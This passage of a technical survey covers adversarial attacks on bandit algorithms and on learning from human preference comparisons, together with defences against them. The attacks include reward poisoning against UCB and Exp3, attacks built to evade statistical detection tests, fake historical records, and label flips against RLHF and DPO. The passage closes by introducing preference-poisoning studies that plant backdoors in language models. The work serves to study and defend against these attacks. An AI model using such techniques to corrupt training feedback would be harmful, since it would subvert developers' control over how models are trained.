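Jun and colleagues showed that an attacker can carry out step 2 without knowing the true means against two common algorithms, UCB (a version of UCB1 for unbounded rewards) and ε-greedy, which plays the arm with the best average except for a shrinking share of random choices. The attacker can work from the rewards seen so far, and the total change it makes to the rewards is still of order log T.

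Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, reduced the total amount by which an attacker has to change the rewards. For UCB and Thompson sampling, Zuo's attack needs a total of about √(log T), and Zuo proved that no successful attack on them can have a total of lower order. For ε-greedy, the total has to be at least of order log T, because the algorithm keeps choosing the better arm at random. In Zuo's simulations of UCB with little noise and two arms with a gap of 1 between their mean rewards, the total over a million rounds averaged 2.4.

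Corruption that small is enough only when rewards are unbounded, because a single report can then be bad enough to keep the learner away from an arm for a very long time. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst possible report is 0, and UCB1 keeps trying an arm with a reported average of 0 until its bonus has shrunk. For the two headlines with click rates of 50% and 40%, that takes about 170 plays of A in a million rounds. By erasing the roughly 85 clicks from those plays, an attacker would make the site lose nearly 100,000 clicks.

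### The same argument for adversarial feedback

The guarantees of Exp3 and related algorithms also concern reported rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) extends the argument to every algorithm whose expected regret on fixed sequences is at most M·T^α, where M is a constant and ½ ≤ α < 1.

1. The attacker uses a rule, fixed in advance, for the reported reward of each arm in each round. The learner sees only the entry for the arm it draws, so its run is the same as an honest run on the altered sequence. Its regret on that sequence is at most M·T^α.
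2. On the altered sequence, the target beats every other arm by at least ρ in every round, so each play of another arm adds at least ρ to the regret.
3. The learner therefore plays the other arms at most M·T^α/ρ times on average.
4. If the attacker never alters the target's rewards, it pays at most 1 in each of those rounds and nothing in the rest. The expected attack cost is at most M·T^α/ρ.

Exp3's random draws don't help, because nothing in the argument requires the attacker to predict them.

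Step 4 requires the target's reward to be at least ρ in every round. If it sometimes falls below ρ, the attacker also has to raise the target's rewards by small amounts that shrink over time, and Ma and Zhou's bound on the total change to the rewards rises to order T^((1+α)/2). For Exp3, α is ½. Leaving out constants, the bound over a million rounds is about 1,000 if the target's reward is always at least ρ and about 32,000 if it isn't. Both bounds shrink toward zero as a fraction of T as T grows.

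### Why lower regret makes the attack cheaper

M·T^α/ρ limits both the number of times the learner plays an arm other than the target and the attack cost, so a better regret rate lowers both limits. Suppose the target arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the better arm always gives 1, which the attacker reports as 0. The regret bounds from earlier sections then give the following limits for a million rounds.

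| Learner | Bound on regret on reported rewards | Most plays of the better arm, and highest attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 1,665 | 3,330 |
| UCB1 | 223 | 446 |
| Tsallis-INF (plain) | 201 | 402 |

Tsallis-INF has the lowest limit here because the altered rewards are also benign. They favour the target by a fixed gap of 0.5, and the algorithm adapts to that gap as it would to a gap in unaltered rewards. The attacker therefore benefits from the same fast learning that makes a best-of-both-worlds algorithm attractive.

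Ma and Zhou proved a partial converse. An attacker who doesn't know which algorithm the learner uses, and who must succeed against every algorithm with regret of order T^α, has to change the rewards by a total of at least order T^α against some of them. Their example is Exp3 with a small learning rate η. If an arm's true rewards are perfect, driving the learner away from it takes a total change of at least about 1/(Kη). With K = 2 arms, that is 500 for η = 0.001 and 5,000 for η = 0.0001. A smaller η makes the learner harder to mislead because each false report changes its probabilities less, but the learner also learns more slowly from honest reports.

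### Attack cost and corruption budget

These results may seem to contradict the corruption bounds, such as BARBAR's, which limit regret on true rewards to about KC plus a small term. If an attack costs only a few hundred, the damage should also be small. However, the two literatures count alterations differently:

- attack cost = Σₜ |reported − true reward of the arm played in round t|
- corruption budget C = Σₜ maxᵢ |reported − true reward of arm i in round t|

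The attack cost never exceeds C, because the maximum in C includes the arm played. But C can be much larger, because it also includes alterations to arms the learner didn't play.

Ma and Zhou ran the example above on Exp3, with the target paying 0.5 and the better arm paying 1. Without an attack, Exp3 played the target in 1.5% of a million rounds. With the attack, the run looked like this:

| Quantity | Value |
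|---|---|
| Share of rounds in which Exp3 played the target | 98.5% |
| Attack cost | about 14,500 |
| Corruption budget C | 1,000,000 |
| Regret on reported rewards | about 7,250 |
| Regret on true rewards | about 493,000 |

The attack cost is higher than the limit of 3,330 in the earlier table because that limit is for a different version of Exp3. The last three rows follow from the definitions. The attacker's rule changes the better arm's reward from 1 to 0 in every round, but the learner sees only 14,500 of these changes. Every change adds 1 to C, including those the learner doesn't see, so C is as large as possible. The KC term in BARBAR's bound would be two million, which is more than any learner can lose, so the damage is consistent with the corruption bounds.

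### Seeing the choice before paying

In the corruption model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary must commit to altered rewards before the learner draws an arm. The attackers in this section act after the draw. We can describe both as adversaries with a list of the rewards they would report for each arm. An adversary that fixes its list before the draw can produce exactly the same run as one that waits, but its corruption is measured by the largest alteration on the list, while the corruption of the one that waits is measured only by the alteration it uses.

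Randomising loses most of its protection when the adversary sees the learner's draw before altering the reward. Suppose a learner plays some arm at 100 random times during 10,000 rounds, and the adversary has a budget of 100. If the adversary must commit before the draw, it can change the arm's reward by 1 in 100 rounds, but the learner will play the arm in only about one of them, so the arm's average moves by about 0.01. If it sees the draw first, it can alter all 100 plays and move the average by as much as 1.

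In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang and colleagues bound a learner's regret on true rewards against the second kind of adversary, where C is a limit on the attack cost. The table leaves out constants and, when the budget is unknown, logarithmic factors.

| | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| C known, bound depends on the gaps | Σ log T / Δᵢ + KC | Σ log T / Δᵢ + KC |
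| C known, bound holds for any gaps | √(KT log T) + KC | √(KT) + KC |
| C unknown, C in a separate term | √(KT) + KC² | √T + C² |
| C unknown, C multiplies the main term | KC√T | C√T |

The last two lower bounds apply only to algorithms whose guarantees have the same form and grow like √T.

When C is known, the wider confidence intervals from the previous section are enough, because they allow for a total change of C whether or not the attacker sees the choice first.

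The factor K in the lower bound is new. Suppose one of ten arms always gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, and an attacker with a budget of 100 reports 0 whenever the learner plays the good arm. The learner sees only zeros until it has played the good arm 100 times. In any order of play, at least one arm will not reach its hundredth play before round 1,000, and if that is the good arm, the learner has lost at least 900. An attacker who had to commit before seeing the learner's choice would run out of budget after 100 rounds, in which a learner that spread its plays evenly would lose about 90.

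When C is unknown and an algorithm has regret R without an attack, an attacker with a budget of order R can force linear regret on true rewards, a result that Zuo attributes to He and colleagues (2022). A budget of order log T is therefore enough to force linear regret on a learner whose regret without an attack is of order log T. This rules out any bound that adds a power of log T to a power of C, which is the form that BARBAR achieves against adversaries who commit first.

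The result also explains the C² in the table. A learner whose regret is about √T without an attack may have linear regret once C reaches order √T, so a separate term in C has to reach order T at that point, as C² does. Over a million rounds, constants aside, that threshold is a budget of 1,000. To keep regret sublinear at larger budgets when C is unknown, a learner has to accept higher regret when there is no attack.

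### Fake records before the run

An attacker doesn't always need to watch the learner. Companies often start a bandit algorithm with historical data, and fake records in that data can influence it long afterwards. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, measure such an attack by the number of fake records it uses. In their setting, each fake reward must be in the valid range, and the attacker can do nothing after deployment.

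The smallest successful attack on UCB needs on the order of K log T records if the target's true mean is well above the lowest possible reward. If the target's true mean is very close to the lowest reward, the number rises to the order of T^(2/3)(K log T)^(1/3). For two arms and a million rounds, these expressions are about 28 and 30,000, ignoring constant factors.

The second case requires a larger attack because the attacker can't make the other arms look worse than the lowest possible reward, so it also has to make the target look better. As the learner plays the target, honest rewards dilute the fake ones. Zeng and colleagues proved that the smallest successful attack in this case uses a substantial share of its records to promote the target. That is closer to real review fraud, where sellers pay for five-star ratings of their own products, than an attack that only pushes down competitors.

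### Attacks that pass statistical tests

Many attacks leave a pattern in the data. When an attacker keeps pushing an arm's average down, the arm's later rewards look as if they came from a different distribution than the earlier ones. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) uses this pattern to detect attacks. After each play of an arm, the learner computes a range around the arm's average that should contain its true mean. If no single value lies in all of the arm's ranges, the learner flags the rewards as altered. Under benign feedback, the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ, which the user sets.

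The simulations used ten arms or more, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and δ = 5%. With ten arms, the range extends 0.36 to either side of an arm's average reward after one play, and 0.056 after 100 plays. Suppose an arm's first reward is 1.0, so its first range is 0.64 to 1.36. If an attacker brings the average down to 0.5 after 100 plays, the new range is 0.44 to 0.56, which doesn't overlap the first, so the test raises an alarm. In the simulations, the test usually detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB, and early enough that the attacker could not keep the learner on the target arm.

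An attacker who knows about the test can keep the average just inside the permitted range, but whether that is enough depends on luck. Suppose the learner starts with an arm other than the target, and the reward in that first round exceeds the target's true mean by more than 0.36, the half-width of the first permitted range. The attacker then can't lower that arm's average far enough without setting off an alarm, and an undetected attack on UCB or ε-greedy almost certainly fails. Arms that the learner tries later don't give this protection, because the attacker can report a very low reward the first time the learner tries each one. If the first-round reward is below the limit, Wang, Wang and Wang give an attack that stays hidden and succeeds with high probability, while changing the rewards by a total of order log T.

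For clicks, this protection disappears. A single click or non-click contains so little information that, with two headlines and δ = 5%, the first range extends about 1.56 to either side. That is wider than the scale from 0 to 1, so no first reward can be high enough. The range narrows slowly with later plays. After 1,000 honest plays of headline A with a click rate of 50%, it still runs from about 40% to 60%. Ignoring noise, an attacker could then bring A's average down to B's 40% without an alarm. The test would catch this only after about 4,000 honest plays.

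Random choices by the learner don't necessarily make hidden attacks harder. The same paper constructs a randomised algorithm with regret of order log T that an attacker can almost always steer without detection. The construction is artificial and doesn't show that Exp3 or Tsallis-INF can be steered in this way. For algorithms that use little randomness, a high first-round reward can still protect the learner, although that reward has to be further above the target's mean.

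Like SAO's tests, the detector can flag ordinary drift as tampering and miss fraud that is constant from the first round. Wang, Wang and Wang suggest that a learner might restart its estimates after an alarm but leave the response to future work.

### What defences cost

A learner can resist an attacker who sees its choice before corrupting the reward by exploring at a constant rate. Zuo's simplest defence plays the arm with the best average most of the time and every other arm with a small fixed probability. If the attacker's budget grows more slowly than T, the true rewards eventually outweigh the false ones. The learner keeps losing some reward to exploration, so its regret is linear in T, but with a low enough exploration rate it can earn 99% of the best possible reward, or any other share below 100%, in a long enough run.

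Zuo tested this with arms that pay 0.5 and 0.2 on average and an attacker who erases rewards from the better arm until a budget of 1,000 runs out. In a calculation without noise, a learner that plays the worse-looking arm in 5% of rounds recovers at about round 67,000. After that, exploration lowers its average reward per round by 0.015. At a rate of 20%, the learner recovers at about round 17,000, but exploration then lowers its average reward per round by 0.06.

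Ma and Zhou tried their attack on ExpRb, a variant of Exp3 that Yang and colleagues designed in 2020 to tolerate a stated amount of corruption. The results below are for the earlier example with a million rounds.

| Learner | Share of plays on the target | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 98.5% | 14,500 |
| ExpRb, prepared for a budget of 1,000 | 98.3% | 17,300 |
| ExpRb, prepared for about 15,800 | 89.7% | 103,000 |
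| ExpRb, prepared for about 251,000 | 63.2% | 368,000 |

ExpRb's larger settings make the attack less effective and force the attacker to corrupt the rewards much more. But only its first setting keeps Exp3's regret rate of about √T, and that setting provides almost no protection against this attack.

In recommendation systems, an attacker may alter the description of the user or item instead of the reward. *Learning to Attack* (2026) tested such attacks on five neural-network algorithms over 5,000 rounds on three real datasets. NeuralTS, which randomizes its choices as in Thompson sampling, had consistently lower regret, while two methods designed for robustness varied in performance by dataset. Randomness may therefore help in practice, at least over short runs, even though in theory it offers little protection against an attacker who sees the choice.

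Low regret on true rewards would not stop every attack either. In one of Ma and Zhou's examples, the better arm gives a reward of 1/√T in each of T rounds and the target arm gives none. A learner that plays only the target for a million rounds has a regret of 1,000, which is within the usual guarantee for adversarial feedback. If two products are almost equally popular, a seller can get a recommendation system to show only one of them without causing much regret by any definition.

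All the attacks above rely on the learner seeing only reported rewards. Rangi and colleagues (2022) let the learner verify a limited number of those rewards, and according to Wang and colleagues, this can help it detect an attack and keep its regret sublinear. The website could verify rewards by asking readers to confirm a sample of its clicks.

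## Guarantees for learning from comparisons with corrupted labels

RLHF uses comparisons instead of scores, so an attacker can corrupt a label only by flipping it. This makes corruption easy to count, since each flip uses one unit of the attacker's budget. But comparisons also make learning harder, because an answer's results depend on which answers it is compared with.

### Dueling bandits and two kinds of winner

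In a dueling bandit with K arms, the learner picks two arms in each round, possibly the same arm twice, and sees only which one won. Under benign feedback, arm i beats arm j with a fixed probability P(i, j).

The Condorcet winner is an arm that beats every other arm more than half the time. The Borda winner is the arm with the highest chance of beating an opponent picked at random from the other arms. The two can differ, as in this example:

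| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average (Borda score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| C | 45% | 5% | – | 25% |

A is the Condorcet winner because it narrowly beats both other arms, but B is the Borda winner because it almost always beats C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two winners can't differ, since the arm with the highest score has the best chance against any opponent. The model would predict from A's narrow lead over B and B's large lead over C that A beats C 96% of the time.

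A Condorcet winner may not exist, for example if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) mentions a standard web-search dataset that has no Condorcet winner. A Borda winner always exists, but which arm wins can depend on which other arms are available. If C were removed from the table, A would win by either definition.

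Most of the theory uses the Condorcet winner and defines an arm's gap Δ as the Condorcet winner's probability of beating it, minus ½. The regret of a round is the average gap of the two arms played. In the table, the regret is 0.05 for playing B against C and 0.025 for playing A against B. Only playing A against itself has zero regret, but the learner gets no information from that comparison.

### Sparring

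Sparring turns a dueling bandit into two ordinary bandit problems. Two copies of a bandit algorithm each choose one arm of the pair. The copy whose arm wins records a loss of 0, and the other records a loss of 1.

Each copy's results depend on an opponent that is also learning, so an arm's win rate can change over time. Suppose that at first the opponent picks among the three arms at random. B then wins 63% of the time and A 53%. The opponent also learns that B wins more often and moves towards it, after which A wins 55% of the time and B only 50%. The best arm for each copy has changed, even though the preferences between arms are fixed. Guarantees like UCB1's therefore don't apply, because they require a fixed reward distribution for every arm.

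Zimmert and Seldin had solved a special case, in which every arm has a utility and its chance of winning depends linearly on the difference in utilities. A stronger opponent then lowers every arm's chances equally, so the gaps stay fixed while the averages move. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, showed that sparring with two copies of Tsallis-INF works whenever there is a Condorcet winner. Their argument is short:

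1. Exactly one copy loses in each round, so the total loss is 1.
2. Let a and b be the arms played. If each copy had instead played a fixed arm k against the other's actual choice, their expected total loss would have been 2 − P(k, a) − P(k, b).
3. The copies' combined regret against k is the difference, P(k, a) + P(k, b) − 1. If k is the Condorcet winner, this equals the gap of a plus the gap of b, which is twice the dueling regret.
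4. The dueling regret is therefore the average of the two copies' regrets. Tsallis-INF's upper bound holds for each copy on any sequence, including one that a learning opponent produces.
5. With fixed preferences, the average also satisfies the self-bounding condition with C = 0, so the usual proof of logarithmic regret goes through.

The self-bounding condition has to hold only for the average, so it doesn't matter that neither copy faces benign feedback on its own.

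The resulting pseudo-regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1 on any sequence of preferences. With fixed preferences and a Condorcet winner, it is at most

Σ (4 ln T + 12)/Δᵢ + 4 ln T + 1/Δ_min + 1.5√K + 8.

For two arms, where the better one wins 60% of the time, this bound is about 748 over a million comparisons. Tsallis-INF's bound for numerical rewards with the same gap was 747, so the guarantee is almost the same when the learner sees only which arm won. For the three arms in the table, the bound is about 2,780. Saha and Gaillard describe their result as the first best-of-both-worlds result for general dueling bandits. Earlier bounds for fixed preferences grew like K² or 1/Δ².

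### Flipped labels in a dueling bandit

The same algorithm tolerates corrupted preferences without taking the corruption budget C as an input. The adversary must choose its corruptions before the learner draws its pair, and C counts every flipped result between the Condorcet winner and another arm, including results for pairs the learner didn't play. Saha and Gaillard show that corruption adds at most 2C to the bound for fixed preferences. One C comes from the self-bounding condition and the other from converting regret on reported preferences into regret on true ones.

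For the two arms above, the bound becomes 748 + 2C. Always playing the worse arm gives a regret of 100,000 over a million comparisons, so the bound is useful only while C is below about 49,600, or 5% of the comparisons. An adversary who flips 10% of the comparisons, all from wins for the better arm to losses, can make the two arms look equal.

Saha and Gaillard tested the algorithm on simulated problems with ten arms, flipping 20% or 40% of the labels at random. It had lower regret than four other dueling bandit algorithms. But random flips are much less harmful than chosen ones. If 20% of labels flip at random, a win rate of 60% falls to 56% and the better arm stays ahead. The feedback is still benign, with a smaller gap, and the ordinary bound limits regret on true preferences to about 2,000. An adversary who chooses which 20% to flip can lower the win rate from 60% to 40%. The learner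 would then settle on the worse arm, and its regret would be nearly 100,000.

### Comparing several arms at once

Akash and colleagues extend these results to a learner that shows m arms at once and sees only the winner. They assume that an arm's chance of winning is an average over pairwise comparisons among the arms shown. Their method, MetaDueling, takes two arms from a dueling bandit algorithm and fills all m places with copies of them. If m is odd, a coin toss determines which arm gets the extra copy.

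Copies of the same arm are also compared with each other, which moves the win rate towards 50%. With four places, an arm that wins 60% of direct comparisons wins 56.7% of these contests. The gap from 50% never shrinks by more than half, so the guarantees still hold with larger constants. With Saha and Gaillard's algorithm, MetaDueling has pseudo-regret of at most 8√(KT) + 2 under adversarial preferences and of order Σ log T / Δᵢ under benign ones.

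However, the adversary in this result is quite limited. It must fix the preferences in advance, and it can vary the size of the Condorcet winner's lead, but the same arm must remain the winner throughout.

For the Borda winner, Akash and colleagues return to detecting and switching with the algorithm SA-MiDEX. Its adversarial regret grows like T^(2/3), and a lower bound shows that this power of T is unavoidable. The learner has to estimate how each arm does against all the others, so it must keep playing weak arms just to compare others against them. In the table, B's lead over A in Borda score comes from its results against C. Over a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

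### Weighting comparisons by uncertainty

These algorithms keep a separate record for every arm, which is impractical when the arms are all the answers a language model could write. A contextual dueling bandit represents each answer to a prompt by d numbers, called features, and usually assumes that the answer's reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner estimates the weights, so it can use a comparison of two answers to learn about answers that nobody has compared.

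*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) studies this problem with a stronger adversary, who sees the chosen pair and the uncorrupted label before deciding whether to flip the label. C is the number of flips.

When a learner predicts preferences from features of the answers, the damage from a flipped label depends on how much data it already has on those features. Suppose it has thousands of comparisons between more and less polite answers, but almost none that involve humour. A false label about humour could then largely determine its estimate for that feature, while one about politeness would have little effect. Di and colleagues' algorithm, RCDB (robust contextual dueling bandit), therefore gives less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are uncertain.

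Let φ be the difference between the two answers' features. RCDB measures the uncertainty of the comparison as

u = √(φᵀ Σ⁻¹ φ),

where the matrix Σ summarises the earlier comparisons and grows in the directions they cover. The comparison gets weight min(1, α/u). The cap α then limits how much any single flip can move the estimate, measured on the same scale as u. With a cap of 0.1, the limits are as follows.

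| Uncertainty u | Weight | Largest effect of a flip, unweighted | Largest effect of a flip, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Together, C flips can move the estimate by at most αC. RCDB sets α to √(d/κ)/C, so this bound is √(d/κ) for every C. The constant κ is the smallest slope of the curve that converts score differences into winning probabilities.

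For example, suppose there are ten features, comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward weights form a vector of length at most 1. Then κ is about 0.105, and flips can add at most 9.8 to the error. Over a million comparisons, with a 1% chance of failure, the learner already allows for an error of about 44 from other sources, mostly chance. Including flips raises the total allowance to about 53, whether the learner is set to tolerate 100 flips or 10,000. But the cap is about 0.1 for 100 flips and 0.001 for 10,000, so a learner set to tolerate more flips must discount many more uncorrupted comparisons and learns more slowly.

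The regret on true rewards is, up to logarithms, at most of order

d√T/κ + dC/κ.

Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (d√T + dC)/κ for some curves, so the dependence on C can't be improved in general. Under Bradley-Terry, 1/κ is about 9.5 when the length limit on the reward weights is 1 and about 405 when the limit is 3. A second version of the algorithm removes 1/κ from the √T term. The factor remains in the term in C because an adversary who sees the pair can save its flips for lopsided comparisons, where the slope is smallest.

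RCDB needs C to set the cap. If C is unknown, the user chooses a tolerance instead. The guarantee holds as long as the number of flips stays below this tolerance, and the bound becomes linear in T otherwise. A tolerance of √T keeps regret on clean labels at the usual order of √T and allows 1,000 flips in a million comparisons, or 0.1%. The result of He and colleagues from the previous section shows that no algorithm can do much better.

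RCDB also doesn't benefit from large gaps. Its guarantee on clean labels is of order √T, while Saha and Gaillard's is of order log T. Di and colleagues tested RCDB only on synthetic data.

### Attack and defence in online RLHF

Theories of online RLHF often let the learner take a series of actions and then ask for a comparison of two complete sequences. For a chatbot, a sequence can be a single answer. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, attack a method that lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm work from comparisons. When the algorithm needs a reward for an answer, the method

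1. returns the earlier estimate if it has already scored this answer;
2. otherwise checks whether all reward functions that fit the data roughly agree on the answer, and returns their value if they do;
3. otherwise has raters compare the answer with a fixed reference answer many times, and converts the share of wins into a reward.

The attacker intercepts the labels in step 3. It leaves labels unchanged for answers that the target policy would give, and replaces all others with labels drawn as if the answer's reward were 0. Suppose the reference answer has a reward of 0 and a good answer has a reward of 1. Honest raters prefer the good answer 73% of the time. The attacker replaces their labels with coin flips, so the method estimates the good answer's reward as 0.

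As in the attack of Jun and colleagues, the attacker has to alter only a little of the feedback to make it look honest under a different reward function, one that makes the target policy best. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that the learner ends up with a nearly optimal policy for that function.

The attack's one restriction is that the reference answer's true reward must be 0 if the target policy would not give that answer. Otherwise the false labels would imply that the reference answer doesn't win half of its comparisons with itself.

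The defence raises the reward estimates by an amount that depends on the attacker's known budget, so that the learner keeps trying answers that may have received false labels. This is similar to widening a confidence interval by C/n in a bandit problem. Without an attack, the algorithm behaves like the undefended one, though presumably only if the developer knows the budget is zero.

Repeated comparisons of the same answer are expensive. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow only one comparison per episode, always against the same reference, and use the weights from RCDB to limit the effect of flips. They also change the goal. Instead of the average reward, the learner maximises the average over the worst fraction q of outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Over T episodes, the main terms of their regret bound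 are

(d/κ)√(T/q) + dC/(κq).

The first term of the bound comes from chance errors and the second from flipped labels. If q = 1, the learner optimizes the ordinary average, and the bound has the same form as RCDB's. If it optimizes only the worst fifth of outcomes (q = 0.2), the first term grows by a factor of 2.2 and the second by a factor of 5. An adversary can concentrate its flips on comparisons that affect those outcomes, where each error counts five times as much.

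Ni and Lai's simulations used a small problem with nine options and four possible outcomes. With 20 flipped labels in 6,000 episodes and q = 0.2, their algorithm's average regret was between 2,600 and 2,700 under four kinds of attack. An unweighted version with the same allowance for corruption had about twice as much regret.

However, an algorithm that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret than theirs, because its smaller confidence sets led it to explore less. In the runs with known outcome probabilities, those sets contained the true rewards throughout eight of ten trials with 60 flips, but not throughout any trial with 80. So over a few thousand episodes, the exploration needed for the guarantee can add more regret than the attack does.

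### Fixed datasets and coverage

Theorems for offline RLHF bound how far the final policy falls short of the best one when an attacker has corrupted a fraction ε of the dataset. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) let the attacker change the answers in a comparison as well as its label.

The harm from a given ε depends on the dataset's coverage, meaning how well it represents the answers that matter. For example, an attacker who may corrupt 1% of 10,000 comparisons can falsify 100 of them. This is enough to falsify a tenth of the evidence about a kind of good answer that appears in 1,000 comparisons, or all of the evidence about one that appears in only 50.

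Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, prove guarantees for several learners that affect one another and have different preferences. They consider two levels of coverage:

- Under uniform coverage, the comparisons vary enough in every direction of the feature space. The error due to corruption is then almost proportional to ε.
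- Under weaker coverage, the data represent only an equilibrium, in which no learner gains by changing its behaviour alone, and such one-sided changes. The error is then of order √ε.

Nika and colleagues report that Mandal and colleagues' methods for a single learner with weaker coverage first gave an error of order ε^(1/4), later improved to √ε. Ignoring constants, the three rates compare as follows.

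| Corrupted share of the data | ε | √ε | ε^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

Removing 99% of the false labels from a dataset therefore reduces the ε term in the error bound a hundredfold under uniform coverage and tenfold under the √ε rate. Collecting more data of the same quality shrinks a separate term in the bound but doesn't change the ε term.

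With uniform coverage, Nika and colleagues fit the reward function by trimmed maximum likelihood, which discards the comparisons that fit worst. They then form the set of reward functions that remain plausible and judge each joint policy by its pessimistic and optimistic values over that set. The method needs ε as an input. Both algorithms that look for an exact type of equilibrium are too slow to use in practice, so the paper also gives a faster algorithm for a looser type.

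*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* trains the reward model to treat false labels as rare outliers. Every comparison gets its own correction to the score difference, and a penalty keeps most corrections at zero. The penalty also limits how much any one comparison can influence the reward model. In the earlier example, where the model scores A above B by 3, a penalty of 0.5 per unit of correction reduces the gradient from a flipped label from 0.95 to 0.5. This helps against labels that contradict a clear preference, but much less against an attacker who flips labels when the two options are nearly equal.

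### Trimming comparisons in DPO

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses the fact that flipping a label changes the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the score difference by 1, whatever that difference is. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt, a flip therefore shifts the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters by β times the difference between the two answers' features. The developer can calculate the size of this shift for every comparison before training, without knowing which labels are false.

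Trim-K takes an upper limit C on the number of flipped labels and removes the C comparisons for which a flip would have the largest effect. It does not try to find the false labels. A softer version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

Trimming also removes honest comparisons, so the guarantee accounts for both the remaining flips and the lost comparisons. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, C is 100, and a flip shifts the gradient by 1.5 for the top 100 comparisons and by 0.5 for the rest. Without trimming, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by up to 0.015. After trimming, they can shift it by about 0.005, but losing the top 100 comparisons can shift it by up to another 0.02, according to the paper's general formula.

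The total of 0.025 is worse than having no defence. The same happens beyond this example, because the formula for the lost comparisons always includes the whole effect that the largest flips would have had without trimming. Under the theorem, trimming is therefore better only if the removed comparisons resemble the rest closely enough that the actual loss is much smaller than the formula allows.

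The experimental results are also mixed. Yang, Xu and Lai used fixed text embeddings to represent 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, and flipped 30% of the labels. They scored each trained policy by its distance from one trained on clean labels, so lower scores are better.

| Attack | Comparison method | Trimming | Softer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips with the largest effect | 0.155 (ordinary DPO) | 0.018 | 0.064 |
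| Flips aimed at a target policy | 0.1296 (regularised DPO) | 0.1176 | 0.1232 |

All three methods in the second row include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The large improvement in the first row is unsurprising because the attacker flipped the comparisons that the method removes. Against the targeted attack, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%. With fewer flips, the harm from removing honest data could outweigh the benefit.

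### Best of both worlds in RLHF

The guarantees differ in what the developer must know and in what happens when the labels are clean.

| Result | Must the budget be known? | Main assumption about preferences | Guarantee on clean labels | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gaillard | No | K arms with a Condorcet winner | Order log T | Simulated arms |
| Di and colleagues | Yes, or a tolerance | Reward linear in known features | Order √T if the tolerance is at most √T | Synthetic data |
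| Yang, Lyu and colleagues (defence) | Yes | Reward function from a known class | Same as the undefended algorithm | Simulations |
| Ni and Lai | Yes, an upper limit | Reward linear in known features | Order √T if the limit is set to zero | Small simulated problem |
| Nika and colleagues | Yes, as a fraction | Reward linear in known features | Error shrinks with more data if ε is set to zero | Theoretical result |
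| Yang, Xu and Lai | Yes, an upper limit | Log-probabilities linear in features | Same as DPO if the limit is set to zero | Text embeddings, without fine-tuning a language model |

Only Saha and Gaillard's algorithm both adapts to clean labels without requiring advance knowledge that they are clean and has a guarantee for arbitrary preferences. It chooses from a fixed list of arms and does not use prompts or features. None of the RLHF guarantees in the table is best-of-both-worlds in this sense.

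Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, come closer. In each episode, M sources, such as raters or automated judges, compare the learner's output with that of a reference policy. Each source may deviate from the ideal preferences by at most ω in total. For example, a rater who prefers an answer 55% of the time when the ideal probability is 60% uses 0.05 of this budget. Over T episodes, the regret on ideal preferences is of order

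√(T/M) + ω,

up to logarithms, and Shi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order. They call this "best-of-both-regimes", but the regimes are small and large deviations. The learner benefits from having more raters when they are accurate and loses only in proportion to ω when they aren't. Even if every rater is perfect, the guarantee remains of order √T, whereas a best-of-both-worlds algorithm would achieve log T.

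Their algorithm also gives less weight to uncertain comparisons. An algorithm that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can have regret of order ω√T. With 10,000 episodes, four raters and ω = 10, its regret is of order 1,000, compared with 60 for the weighted algorithm, leaving out constants in both cases.

Extra raters reduce only the statistical term. If all four raters in this example consistently deviated by five percentage points, ω would be 500, ten times the statistical term of 50. The lower bound implies that, in the worst case, no algorithm could avoid a loss of that order, no matter how many more raters with the same bias the developer hired.

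## Experiments on poisoned preference data

Researchers have tested the guarantees for corrupted comparisons mostly on simulated problems. In work on preference poisoning, researchers take the attacker's side. They add or relabel comparisons, train a language model on them, and count how often it behaves as the attacker wants. In most of these studies, they try to plant a backdoor, which is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger.

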